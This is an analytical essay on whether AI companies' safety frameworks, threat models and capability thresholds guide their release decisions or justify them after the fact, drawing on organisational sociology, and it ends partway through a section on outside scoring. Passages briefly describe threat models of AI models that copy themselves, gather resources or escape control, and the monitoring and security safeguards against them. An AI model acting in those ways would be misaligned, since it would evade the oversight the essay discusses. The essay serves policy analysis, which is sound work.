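# Threat models in AI labs' safety frameworks: guidance for decisions or justification after the fact

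## Threat models, capability thresholds and the safety frameworks that use them

In AI safety, a threat model is a step-by-step account of how an AI model could lead to a specific serious harm. It describes who acts, what the model adds to what that person could already do, and what happens as a result. The companies that build the most capable models include threat models in their safety frameworks, which are published policies for detecting and responding to dangerous abilities. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework.

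METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The most common threats in them are a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, one that helps attackers carry out or automate cyberattacks, and one that does the work of expert AI researchers and so speeds up AI development beyond anyone's ability to oversee it. Some companies add others, such as models that copy themselves from server to server or manipulate people on a large scale.

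### The five steps

On paper, a framework gets from a threat to a decision like this:

1. The company writes a threat model.
2. It works out what an AI model would have to be able to do for that harm to become a real prospect, and writes this down as a capability threshold.
3. It tests new models against the threshold.
4. If a model reaches the threshold, the company puts stronger safeguards in place.
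5. It decides whether to release the model, hold it back, or stop developing it.

Google DeepMind describes the link between threat models and capability thresholds most plainly. In the passages that METR reproduces, the company first identifies the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then defines its thresholds as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to follow one of them. OpenAI keeps a threat model for each risk category it tracks, and an internal safety group reviews and approves each one. Meta starts with a catastrophic outcome, describes scenarios that could produce it, and asks whether a model would "uniquely enable" any of them.

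The middle steps together make an if-then commitment, a promise of the form "if a model can do X, safeguards Y must be in place". Anthropic used the term for its own policy in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the post that introduced the policy's third version. People can support such a promise without agreeing in advance about how dangerous AI will become. The nonprofit METR argued in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) that both people who want a moratorium on AI development and people who think it too early to worry could support one, because development would stop if tests found dangerous abilities and continue otherwise. METR added the important condition that the tests must be accurate enough.

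### One example, from threat to decision

Take the case that nearly every framework covers, a novice who wants a biological weapon.

METR wrote in 2023 that someone with enough biological expertise could probably already build a dangerous weapon without AI, and might cause a pandemic, but that few people have that expertise. A language model could make it widely available by guiding a would-be terrorist with modest training through the laboratory work, so many more people could attempt an attack. A critic could dispute this threat model's assumption that a lack of knowledge holds most such people back more than a lack of materials or hands-on skill does.

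A capability threshold restates a threat model as a description of what an AI model can do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, since replaced, set the threshold at a model that could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. The High threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables a novice to create a known biological or chemical threat. Amazon's threshold is a model that would enable a non-expert to "reliably produce and deploy" a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

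Every "counterfactual" threshold requires the company to choose a baseline, because it measures marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what is already possible. OpenAI compares its model with the tools available in 2021, a fixed baseline. Amazon compares its model with other publicly available research and tools. As those public tools improve, a model that would have crossed Amazon's threshold one year might fall short of it the next, even if its capabilities haven't changed.

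Nobody can test a threat model by carrying it out, so companies use indirect tests. One is to compare a new model with an older one. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, gives the example of checking whether a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than one the company has already evaluated. If it does, the company can infer that the new model is probably no riskier. Another indirect test is the uplift trial, in which researchers compare how well people do a task with and without the model's help. METR reports that for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, Anthropic ran uplift trials with novices, checked how far the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and scored it on a public set of biology questions.

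None of these tests gives a result that can simply be compared with a threshold. OpenAI reported that its deep research system, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known threats, a judgement it had to make from several imperfect results. A company that wants to proceed without new safeguards has to rule out the threshold, which means concluding from tests and judgement that the model has not reached it. A weak test makes this too easy. In a review of its policy's first year, available on the policy's update page (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low.

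If the model reaches the threshold, the company must stop users from getting help with weapons from it and stop outsiders from stealing its weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's restrictions. Under its October 2024 plans to prevent misuse, Anthropic would vet customers who needed looser restrictions. Automated classifiers would screen questions and answers as they passed, slower and more thorough classifiers would check the conversations afterwards, and a response team would block any trick that got through. To protect the weights, Anthropic planned to require more than one person to approve access and to plant fake copies to catch intruders.

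The developer must then decide whether to deploy the model or keep developing it. Under the 2.x versions of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model if it was far enough below the threshold, or if it had crossed the threshold and the required safeguards were ready. METR had said that a developer should not deploy a model, even to its own staff, if it cannot stop users from getting weapons help. If a developer cannot protect the weights, METR said, it should secure them as well as it can and develop no more models with such abilities until its security improves. OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before it releases a model at High. For a model at Critical, the level above, it requires safeguards during development, even if the company does not plan to release the model.

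Of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison, nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment, and eight have conditions for halting development.

### Where the frameworks came from

The idea for these frameworks came from METR in 2023, when the group was still called ARC Evals and was advising several companies. Anthropic published the first one on 19 September 2023 and credited ARC Evals with the approach. METR published its own general account a week later.

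Anthropic built the first version of its safety framework around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), numbered tiers of safeguards modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. It placed its models at the time at ASL-2, for systems with early signs of dangerous abilities that were not yet useful to an attacker. ASL-3 was for models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to write that tier's measures before it had a model at ASL-3.

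METR expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. It called the policies a first step that companies could take by themselves, with regulation to follow. It also suggested that a developer could exceed its own limits if it believed its rivals' progress posed unacceptable risks and it had exhausted other remedies. The developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

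OpenAI published its framework in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Later that month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish such frameworks, and four more joined them afterwards. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an undated index of the documents, lists six signatories with nothing published, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The early adopters kept revising their frameworks, and Anthropic had reached its eighth version by May 2026.

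### What gives them outside force

For two years, the frameworks were public promises that companies could change when they liked. Governments have since begun to rely on them.

California's Senate Bill 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk by harms such as death or serious injury to more than 50 people in a single incident. In November 2026 the state announced next steps towards mandatory standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

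The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups New York's RAISE Act with the laws of California and Illinois as legislation on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

Companies can sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached.

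The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to read the auditor's reports, and President Trump called the terms "morally binding" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies have until 31 December to hire their auditors (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), but the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

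These measures make it harder for a company to ignore its framework, but they do much less to determine what the framework contains. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) explains that California's approach lets companies design their own risk practices and gives government bodies the power to verify what the companies claim. According to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026), the accord's auditors will assess whether a company's controls work. This is different from assessing whether the threat model behind the controls is right, so a company can comply fully with a threshold that it has set too high.

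### Forwards or backwards

Much therefore depends on how companies arrive at their threat models, and the five steps can be followed in either direction. Suppose a company plans to release a model next month and the biology tests come back unclear. Someone has to decide what counts as significant help, whether to compare the model with a search engine or a rival's product, and whether a novice with good advice would still be unable to do the lab work. These are fair questions, and an honest analyst could answer them all in the company's favour. But a team that knows the release date can also start there and work back to a threat model that permits the release, and the document it publishes may look the same.

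Anthropic's policy, the first of these frameworks, could already be read as guidance for decisions or as justification after the fact. Anthropic announced that the policy implicitly required it to pause training if its models advanced faster than its safety measures, and in the same post assured customers that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude. The two statements are consistent because Anthropic had put its existing models in a tier whose requirements largely matched its existing practice. The models may have belonged in that tier in 2023, or the company may have defined the tiers to fit products it already meant to keep selling.

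The threat models in safety frameworks may shape a company's decisions or justify what it had already planned. Which of these they do may vary by company, and by threshold within the same company.

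## How to tell analysis that guides a decision from analysis that justifies it

The guidance hypothesis is that the company would have decided differently if its threat analysis had come out differently. The justification hypothesis is that it would have gone ahead anyway and written a different analysis. Nobody can rerun the decision to find out which is true, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs. Sociologists who studied schools, hospitals, oil companies and government agencies described many of these signs decades before AI companies had safety frameworks.

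### Why organisations produce analysis they do not use

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, distinguished an organisation's formal structure (its departments, policies and procedures on paper) from its staff's daily work. They argued that many organisations adopt formal structure because investors, courts, regulators and the public expect it, whereas the usual view was that it exists to coordinate the work. A safety department, for example, makes a firm look responsible rather than negligent, whether or not it makes anyone safer.

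When the expected procedures get in the way of the work, an organisation would lose support if it dropped them and efficiency if it followed them closely. Managers therefore let the work diverge from the procedures, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. They keep goals vague, leave the work to professionals, avoid collecting data on results and turn inspection into a ceremony. Outsiders such as accrediting agencies and boards of trustees go along with this because they also tend to take credentials and evaluations at face value.

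Of their examples, the econometric forecast is the closest to a threat model. A company hires economists whose analyses help sell its plans to investors and customers, though "no one may read, understand, or believe them". If a plan fails, the managers can use the analysis to show that they were prudent.

Meyer and Rowan expected this mostly where outsiders find it hard to judge the product. A customer can inspect a car, but the output of a school or a research unit is harder to judge, and a threat model for a catastrophe that has never happened must be harder still. A company would expect a year without a catastrophe if its analysis was good, but most of the time it would see the same if its analysis was bad.

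Martha Feldman and James March asked a similar question about information in 1981. As Eight to Late's *The unspoken life of information in organisations* (2012) summarises their paper, people in organisations ask for reports and don't read them, or act first and receive the information later. If they gathered information to make decisions, they would gather it beforehand and use what they had before asking for more. Feldman and March argued that people behave this way because gathering information is a sign of competence. A manager with a thick file appears to decide properly, even if the file played no part in the decision.

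Organizations can have innocent reasons for collecting information they don't use. Managers know that many of their decisions will look wrong later, so they collect more information than they can use to cover whatever might happen. Firms also monitor things that matter only if something goes wrong. Unread evaluations are therefore poor evidence that anyone had decided in advance.

A story in teaching material from the Open University is a clearer case of justification. A lecturer asked how a new appraisal system was working in Taiwan and was told in class that it was working fine. After lunch, two managers explained that they still met each year to decide whom to promote, as they always had, and then a couple of them went into another room and wrote appraisals that would produce that result. Anyone who read only the appraisals would have thought the system was working as designed.

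Carol Weiss, who had worked for years with the US government, wanted to know when research does change a decision. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* sets out the seven meanings of "use" that she distinguished in 1979. The one most people have in mind is problem-solving, in which officials commission a study and act on the answer. Weiss listed what this requires, including:

- a well-defined decision, and people with the authority to make it
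- a question that information can help to settle
- clear findings that arrive while those people are still deciding
- no strong political interest on the other side.

She thought this combination was rare. More often, officials had already taken a stand because of their interests or ideology, and used research as ammunition. Sometimes the findings hardly mattered, as when an agency funded research to deflect criticism or to gain academic allies who would defend its budget.

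Safety frameworks meet the first of Weiss's conditions fairly well, because an if-then commitment specifies the decision in advance and often who will make it. They meet the last two poorly, because tests for dangerous abilities seldom give clear findings and a company planning a release has a strong interest at stake. So even a company whose staff are all honest might get less guidance from its threat models than its framework implies.

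### Plans for disasters that nobody can control

In *Mission Improbable* (1999), the disaster sociologist Lee Clarke called disaster plans "fantasy documents" if they have no chance of working but still reassure people. Guillén (2001), in a review of the book, thought its main contribution was to explain how managers turn uncertainty into a risk that people will accept. They liken a disaster nobody has experienced to one they handle often. Because electric utilities regularly restore power after storms, they modelled their plans for nuclear accidents on plans that had worked for natural disasters. The US Postal Service had a plan for nuclear war that included lines of command and replacements for dead managers, but in the early 1980s members of Congress asked who would be left to write letters or pay bills.

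Clarke had already examined one such plan closely. He spent ten days in Alaska in July 1989, four months after the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled about 260,000 barrels of oil. Alyeska, the company that ran the Alaska pipeline for seven oil companies, had a 248-page plan for spills in those waters. *Organizational Foresight and the Exxon Oil Spill* describes two scenarios in the plan, one for a spill of 4,000 barrels and another for 200,000. Alyeska included the second only because state regulators had insisted on it, and opened it by saying that such a spill was highly unlikely.

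Both scenarios assumed good visibility, low waves, flawless communications and agencies that all knew their jobs. For the larger spill, Alyeska assumed even lighter winds than for the smaller one, and predicted that only 5% of the oil would remain in the environment. In the actual spill, the barge that should have carried the floating barriers had not been loaded, which caused a ten-hour delay. Responders had 4,000 gallons of chemical dispersant and needed nearly 500,000. By the third day, winds had reached 70 miles an hour.

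Clarke did not think a cynical wish to save money adequately explained Alyeska's plan, because the state regulators had approved it and the Coast Guard had been cutting back its own monitoring of ships. After twelve years without a catastrophic spill, everyone involved had come to treat good news as evidence and to disregard bad news, a habit that Clarke called the disqualification heuristic. In a related study of the Shoreham nuclear plant on Long Island, Clarke and Perrow examined how organisations use plans to justify complex systems to themselves as well as to others. If they are right, people can write after-the-fact justification in good faith, so the sincerity of staff is weak evidence against it.

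Clarke did not think all disaster planning is like this. He told Grist (2010), an environmental magazine, that the chemical industry generally plans well and that airlines are first-rate at it. Pilots can report risky situations anonymously and without fear of reprisals, so airlines hear about many small failures before a large one. Companies that write threat models for AI catastrophes have no comparable record to learn from, so they are closer to the oil companies.

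Abrahamson and Beaumard (2008), in *What Lies Behind Organizational Facades and How Organizational Facades Lie*, view pretence more favourably. They use "façade" to mean a front that people put up to reassure those their organisation depends on. A rational façade makes a firm look well run, a progressive one makes it look up to date, and a reputation façade makes it look respectable and solvent.

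The main case is the American research outpost of a French industrial group, referred to as Sogenious Labs. Its engineers chose projects they liked and then searched the group for a business unit with a matching problem. When the parent company's shares lost more than 40% of their value, headquarters told the lab to align its research with the group's strategy. Because executives were about to visit, the engineers spent two weeks making slides, mixed finished work with unfinished work, looked up the right jargon on the corporate website, and reorganised themselves into five departments that matched the parent's five markets.

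The executives were delighted and presented the lab as an example to other subsidiaries, while the engineers went back to their old projects. But the group's Chinese subsidiary believed the slides, actually adopted the new organisation and succeeded with it.

### Four places where a plan can shape the analysis

A company that has already decided to release a model can skew its threat analysis through four choices: which threats to include, where to set the threshold, how to interpret the test results, and which safeguards to accept as sufficient. An honest company also has to use judgement in each of these choices, so they are hard to police.

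The least noticeable way to make an analysis justify a decision is to leave out a threat. If a framework doesn't cover models that manipulate people on a large scale, the company has no threshold or test for that threat. Alyeska's oil spill plan would have left out large spills without the regulators. But a company may also leave out a threat because nobody knows how to measure it or because the scenario is too speculative to act on.

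A company has more discretion in setting the threshold. A phrase such as "significantly help" can cover anything from the help a better search engine gives to the help a patient laboratory supervisor gives. A team that knows roughly what its next model will be able to do can word the threshold to sit just above those abilities. The team may also be right that abilities below the threshold are harmless, and a threshold that every model crosses would be useless.

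Test results need interpretation too. Suppose a model gives good written advice on making a biological weapon, but the volunteers it advises still fail in the laboratory. One analyst could conclude that practical skill is the barrier and that the model has not reached the threshold, while another could conclude that the volunteers needed more time. A company with a launch date has a reason to prefer the first conclusion.

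A company has to decide how determined an attacker its safeguards must stop, and it may choose one that its existing safeguards can already stop. Alyeska's planners did something similar when they assumed weather in which their equipment would work. A company might defend a modest standard by saying that no private firm can keep out the best-equipped foreign intelligence services, and that companies will ignore a requirement nobody can meet.

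Outsiders can see which threats a company lists and how it words its thresholds, because both are in the published framework, and they can compare these across companies and over time. They see less of how the company interprets test results and approves safeguards, because it does both internally and then publishes its conclusion and as much of the evidence as it chooses.

### Tests an outsider can apply

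One test is whether the analysis predates the plan. In the Taiwanese story this test is conclusive, because the managers chose the winners before they wrote the appraisals. It is less conclusive for AI models. Every developer planned to build more capable models before it wrote a framework, so the test has to be applied to a particular release, and outsiders rarely know when the company set the release date. An analysis written after a plan can also serve as a check on it, provided that someone is still willing to cancel the plan. Publication dates help only a little, since a company may publish an analysis long after completing it.

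A decision that goes against a company's commercial interests is better evidence that analysis guided it. If a company delays a profitable model, withholds it from some customers or stops training because of risks it found in its threat analysis, it has done something that mere justification would not have required. Filing a report or adding a filter that the company already wanted for other reasons doesn't count, because the company gives up little by doing so. A delay that a company attributes to safety may also have been an engineering delay. A company that has never held back a model may still let analysis guide its decisions, since it would have had no reason to hold one back if all its models were harmless.

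Revisions are easier to observe than motives, and an outsider can check whether they loosen a commitment just before it would bind. That pattern suggests the analysis is there to justify decisions already made. Loosening a rule that was years from applying is weaker evidence of this. Tightening a rule just before it applies is evidence against it, and deserves as much weight as a loosening, because counting only the suspicious changes would bias the conclusion.

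The final test is whether someone without a stake can overrule the company's reading of the results. That person would need to see the evidence, have the power to block a release, and not depend on the company for a living. An auditor who checks only that a company followed its own procedure does not satisfy this test. An arrangement can also seem to pass and still fail, as in Alaska. State regulators could demand changes to Alyeska's plan, and they did demand the larger scenario, but they then approved a version with five-knot winds. The state government drew 85% of its budget from oil, so the regulators had a stake in the outcome. In aviation the incentives favor safety, partly because, as the accident researcher Charles Perrow liked to say, the elites are on the planes too.

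This last test is about whether a company has the opportunity to fit its analysis to a decision. A company with no outside check may still read its results honestly, so the test mainly helps outsiders judge how far to trust the company's own account on the other three tests.

### How much one suspicious revision proves

People who suspect a company of rationalising tend to rely on the timing of its revisions. A calculation with invented numbers shows how strongly that timing can support their suspicion.

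Take an observer who starts at even odds between guidance and justification. Suppose that a company which uses its framework for justification has a 0.6 probability of loosening a threshold just before a model reaches it, and that a company which uses its framework for guidance has a 0.2 probability of doing so. The observer then sees a loosening. By Bayes' rule, the probability of justification is now

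0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%.

That is a substantial move from 50%. But the 0.2 assumes that honest companies seldom revise at such moments, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Staff study a threshold hardest when a model is getting close to it. They run the relevant tests properly for the first time, and discover that the wording was vague or that the threshold would catch a harmless model. If honest learning clusters before releases in this way, the 0.2 might be 0.4, and the result becomes

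0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%.

After the loosening, this observer is only as suspicious as someone who began at 60% was before it. With the same 0.6 and 0.4, someone who gave justification a 20% chance beforehand should give it about 27% afterwards. This is one reason people who trust a company and people who don't can read the same revision and still disagree.

Several revisions would be stronger evidence than one, but only to the extent that each adds new information. Three changes that the same team made in the same month under the same pressure are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

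One costly safety decision can outweigh a revision that loosens the framework. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has a 0.3 probability of making such a decision if its analysis guides decisions, and 0.05 if the analysis only justifies them. An observer who started at even odds, then saw both the loosening (0.6 under justification, 0.4 under guidance) and the costly decision, should put justification at 20%, if the two pieces of evidence are independent. The gap between 0.3 and 0.05 is large because a company that only wants to justify its choices has little reason to give up revenue, whereas honest and dishonest companies both have reasons to edit a document.

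When a company loosens its safety framework, the change is more likely to reflect honest learning if the company explains what it learned, publishes the result that changed its mind and tightens something else at the same time. Honest learning is less likely if the company gives no reason, or gives one that would have applied equally well a year earlier.

### The mixed hypothesis, and what can be said for justification

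Analysis can both guide and justify decisions. On the mixed hypothesis, a company decides for commercial or strategic reasons to keep building frontier models and keep pace with its rivals, and its threat models then guide decisions within that plan. They might determine which questions its AI models refuse, how much it spends on security, and whether it delays a launch by three weeks, but no finding would lead it to skip a generation of models.

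Weiss's work partly supports this. She wrote that studies occasionally have a direct effect, but "usually on relatively low-level narrow-gauge decisions". A safety team could have a lot of influence over such decisions but none over the lab's strategy.

The mixed hypothesis means that the test of whether a lab gave something up must also consider how much it gave up relative to its plan. A short delay fits both guidance and the mixed hypothesis. Giving up a product line, or letting a rival lead for a year, would be hard to explain unless the threat analysis could override the plan.

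It also makes the evidence from revisions even weaker. As an invented example, suppose the three hypotheses start out equally likely, and the probability of a loosening is 0.6 under justification, 0.5 under the mixed hypothesis and 0.4 under guidance. After one loosening, their probabilities are 40%, 33% and 27%, which differ only slightly.

The mixed hypothesis could become unfalsifiable, because someone who holds it can attribute every safeguard to the threat model and every release to the plan. It is useful only if they state beforehand how far the threat model will influence decisions, for example that the company will delay a model by weeks but not by a year, and accept that they were wrong if the company does otherwise.

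Justification can also be useful, because a company that has to justify one decision in public may have less freedom in the next. Once it has published a reason for releasing one model, its staff and critics can ask whether the same reason applies to the next. Abrahamson and Beaumard reported something like this at Sogenious Labs, where managers felt obliged to live up to the reputation they had invented, and employees worked long hours to make it true. Meyer and Rowan had already written that people who take part in a ceremony often commit themselves to making things work behind the scenes.

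The evidence for this is thin. Sogenious Labs is a single disguised firm, and the chapter is somewhat inconsistent about it, since it also says that after the visit "nothing truly changed" and that hardly anyone read the new intranet. Abrahamson and Beaumard thought that a progressive façade worked best when nobody believed in it too much or felt too closely bound by it, which is close to the opposite of discipline. They also discuss Enron, the energy company whose employees posed as busy traders in a sham trading room to impress visitors, and there the pretence never became real.

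Justification can also make the next decision worse. Guillén noticed that Clarke wavered between saying that fantasy documents have no effect on daily work and saying that they lead people to relax. Guillén thought the second view was probably right, because people who believe a good plan exists put less effort into prevention.

So the defence depends on how specific the public reasons are. A company that says only "We judged the risk acceptable" commits itself to almost nothing. If it says it released a model because novices with the model's help still failed at a named laboratory task, critics can apply the same test to the next model, and the company will need a new argument when the novices succeed.

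## What the published texts show about where thresholds come from

A company that derived a threshold from a threat model should be able to publish the derivation. It would cover the harm, what an attacker lacks, which model ability would supply it, and why the threshold belongs at that level rather than slightly higher or lower. The published frameworks contain parts of this argument. Several companies explain why an ability would be dangerous, but none states what probability of catastrophe it would accept, and the level of a threshold depends on that.

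### The reasons for the first thresholds

In the first version of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic defined a catastrophe as something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, caused directly by an AI model and impossible without it. A model could reach ASL-3 by substantially increasing the risk of catastrophic misuse, or by passing half of a set of tasks that tested whether it could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

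Anthropic had worked out the threat behind the self-copying threshold in some detail. It thought a model at that level would probably fail to survive in the real world and would not get past even simple security. It worried instead about theft, because there was a small risk that someone could improve a stolen copy enough for it to survive and spread, so most of the safeguards it required before training such a model were security measures.

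Anthropic set its threshold for biological weapons, including the phrase "substantially increase", before it had finished the threat model. It wrote that it "will determine threat models and capabilities" with biosecurity experts, and admitted that people still disagreed about the threat models. It had some evidence from testing an earlier AI model for biological risks, and it had a good reason to commit itself before the analysis was complete.

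Three months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels of risk in each of four categories: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. Beside each level OpenAI printed a "rationale for threshold". These are its levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, in shortened form:

| Level | What the model can do | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
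| Low | Give information about as useful as a textbook or search engine | Little changes |
| Medium | Help existing experts create a known threat | Experts work faster, but they already have the knowledge and a reputation |
| High | Help someone with basic training create a threat, or let an expert develop a new one | Far more people could make a weapon, and defences against new threats are weaker |
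| Critical | Help anyone create a known threat, let an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or do the whole job without people | An attack could kill millions, or attackers could work on an unprecedented scale |

These are short threat models, because they identify the attacker and what he lacks. OpenAI reasoned similarly about cyberattacks. It set its High threshold at finding ways into well-defended targets, because attackers can already buy weaker exploits cheaply and a model that produced more of them would not remove a bottleneck.

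OpenAI's reasons explain its risk levels better than they explain the decisions attached to them. Under its framework, OpenAI could release a model rated Medium after safeguards and keep developing one rated High. A model rated Medium for persuasion writes as convincingly as a typical newspaper op-ed, and OpenAI expected it to be a significant aid to scammers. Allowing its release may have been right, since ordinary scams are not catastrophes, but OpenAI gave no argument for allowing release at Medium and forbidding it at High. It called its levels "speculative". In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi liked much of the document but said the Critical thresholds, and the High threshold for autonomy, seemed too high. OpenAI's rationales can't settle that disagreement because they don't specify how much risk is too much.

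*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), published a month after Google DeepMind's first framework, listed Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI as companies that used threat models to set thresholds. It also noted that all three mostly asked whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, and seldom how likely it was to do so. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict as well as too lax, since a dangerous ability might do no harm if few malicious people can get access to the model.

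Google DeepMind's later wording defines a threshold as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause a severe harm. Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, doubt that such a minimal set always exists. A model might help someone engineer a pathogen because it knows a lot of practical biology, can learn any skill quickly, or can plan and delegate a long project. Any one of these could be enough, so a threshold that covers one could miss a model that has another.

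### Did any threshold apply on the first day?

Anthropic placed its best model, Claude 2, at ASL-2. Claude 2 sometimes gave hard-to-find information about catastrophic misuse, but too unreliably to add much risk, and tests on a similar model had put it "strictly below ASL-3". OpenAI published no rating, and its scorecard was a template with the letters X and Y in place of results. But it barred itself from releasing anything above Medium and kept selling ChatGPT, so it must in effect have judged its released models to be at Medium or below.

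So neither framework took a product off the market when it was published. Anthropic did immediately commit to testing for signs of ASL-3 after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods, and to designing the tests to give warning well before a model became dangerous. Its other duties at ASL-2 largely matched what it was already doing.

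If a company's existing models easily met the requirements of its framework when it was published, that is weak evidence that the company wrote the framework to justify decisions it had already made. The companies were writing rules for models that did not exist yet. A company that believed its current product could cause a catastrophe should have withdrawn it without waiting for a policy.

A company's forecast of when its next threshold would apply is more informative. Anthropic predicted that the ASL-3 requirements would be "difficult, binding constraints" that might become relevant within a year or two, and said that its next generation of models might qualify. It first activated ASL-3 in May 2025, twenty months later. A company that wanted only to justify its plans had little reason to set an expensive threshold so close. This is modest evidence that the threshold was meant to guide decisions.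 The evidence would be stronger if Anthropic had not kept the power to amend the policy, with its board's approval, before reaching the threshold.

### Capability, risk and outcome thresholds

The thresholds discussed so far are all capability thresholds. A risk threshold instead states how much harm is acceptable and how likely it may be. Under US aviation rules, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 as unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

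Koessler and colleagues explain how a company could derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold. The company first decides how much risk is tolerable. It then builds a threat model, which maps the paths from a model's abilities to harm, and estimates how the risk rises as those abilities improve. Finally, it sets the capability threshold at the point where the estimated risk would exceed the tolerable level if the company added no safeguards.

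Nobody can check whether a threshold is set correctly without knowing the tolerable level of risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people a year seriously attempt a biological attack and each has a 0.1% chance of success, so the yearly risk is about 0.2%. A model just below the threshold raises this to five attempts with a 0.2% chance each, for a risk of about 1%. A model at the threshold raises it to ten attempts with a 0.5% chance each, or about 5%.

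The company would release the weaker model without new safeguards, accepting an increase of 0.8 percentage points. If society would tolerate an increase of one point, the threshold is about right. If it would tolerate only a tenth of a point, the threshold is much too high, and if it would tolerate ten points, the threshold is stricter than necessary. The threat model is the same in all three cases, so a critic who agreed with every number in it would still have no way to show that the company had put the threshold in the wrong place.

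Some outsiders have proposed figures. *Responsible Scaling*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, tentatively suggests that companies choose a yearly probability of harm as the threshold for ASL-4, from a range with an upper end of one in 10,000, and set the ASL-3 threshold a hundred times lower. A company that chose the upper end would apply ASL-3 to any model whose yearly risk before safeguards was above one in a million.

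Companies have a fair reason for not yet basing their thresholds on risk estimates. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that aviation regulators have records of past failures and understand why aircraft fail, whereas AI developers have almost no past catastrophes to count. Capability thresholds are a compromise, since a company can at least test for a capability. Koessler and colleagues agree that risk estimates are unreliable. They think a company should use risk thresholds to inform its capability thresholds, but not to determine them.

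Risk thresholds would shift motivated reasoning from deciding how much risk is acceptable to estimating the risk. A company that fixes its tolerable level in advance can't wait for an estimate and then declare it acceptable, but it has more reason to make the estimate come out low. Motivated reasoning would be easier to detect in the estimate, because regulators could ask separate experts to estimate each step of an attack and compare their answers with the company's.

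Meta's February 2025 framework sets outcome thresholds by starting from a catastrophe and working back to the abilities a model would need to help cause it. One such outcome is a fully automated break-in at a large company with up-to-date defences. In this scenario, a model gets into the network, finds valuable data and steals it or holds it to ransom, either for much less than criminals would charge or in much less time. The enabling ability is solving complex capture-the-flag challenges (hacking exercises) at a professional level.

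Meta's approach to cyber risk has the clearest published reasoning from a harm to the ability a model would need to cause it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, write that the industry's cyber thresholds "typically lack grounding in specific threat models", and they describe Meta's approach as distinct from the others. But the last step in Meta's reasoning is open to doubt, because a model that wins hacking contests may still fail against a real company whose staff notice the intrusion. Meta also lists "widespread economic damage" from fraud as an outcome, but gives no amount.

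Adding numbers to thresholds would not necessarily show how developers chose them. Magic, a smaller developer, set one of its cyber thresholds at a model that cuts an expert attacker's cost of finding new software flaws, or of breaking critical infrastructure, at least tenfold. That is easier to test than "significantly help", but a reader still can't tell why Magic chose ten rather than three or thirty.

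### How outsiders scored the frameworks

The most detailed outside assessment came in December 2025 from SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates companies' risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and responds to risks, and who is in charge. Two researchers scored the companies first, and two others reviewed the scores.

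Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%. G42, an Emirati company whose framework SaferAI had helped write, scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%. Cohere was last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its rivals' best passage on every criterion would have scored 54%.

Several of the criteria bear directly on where thresholds come from:

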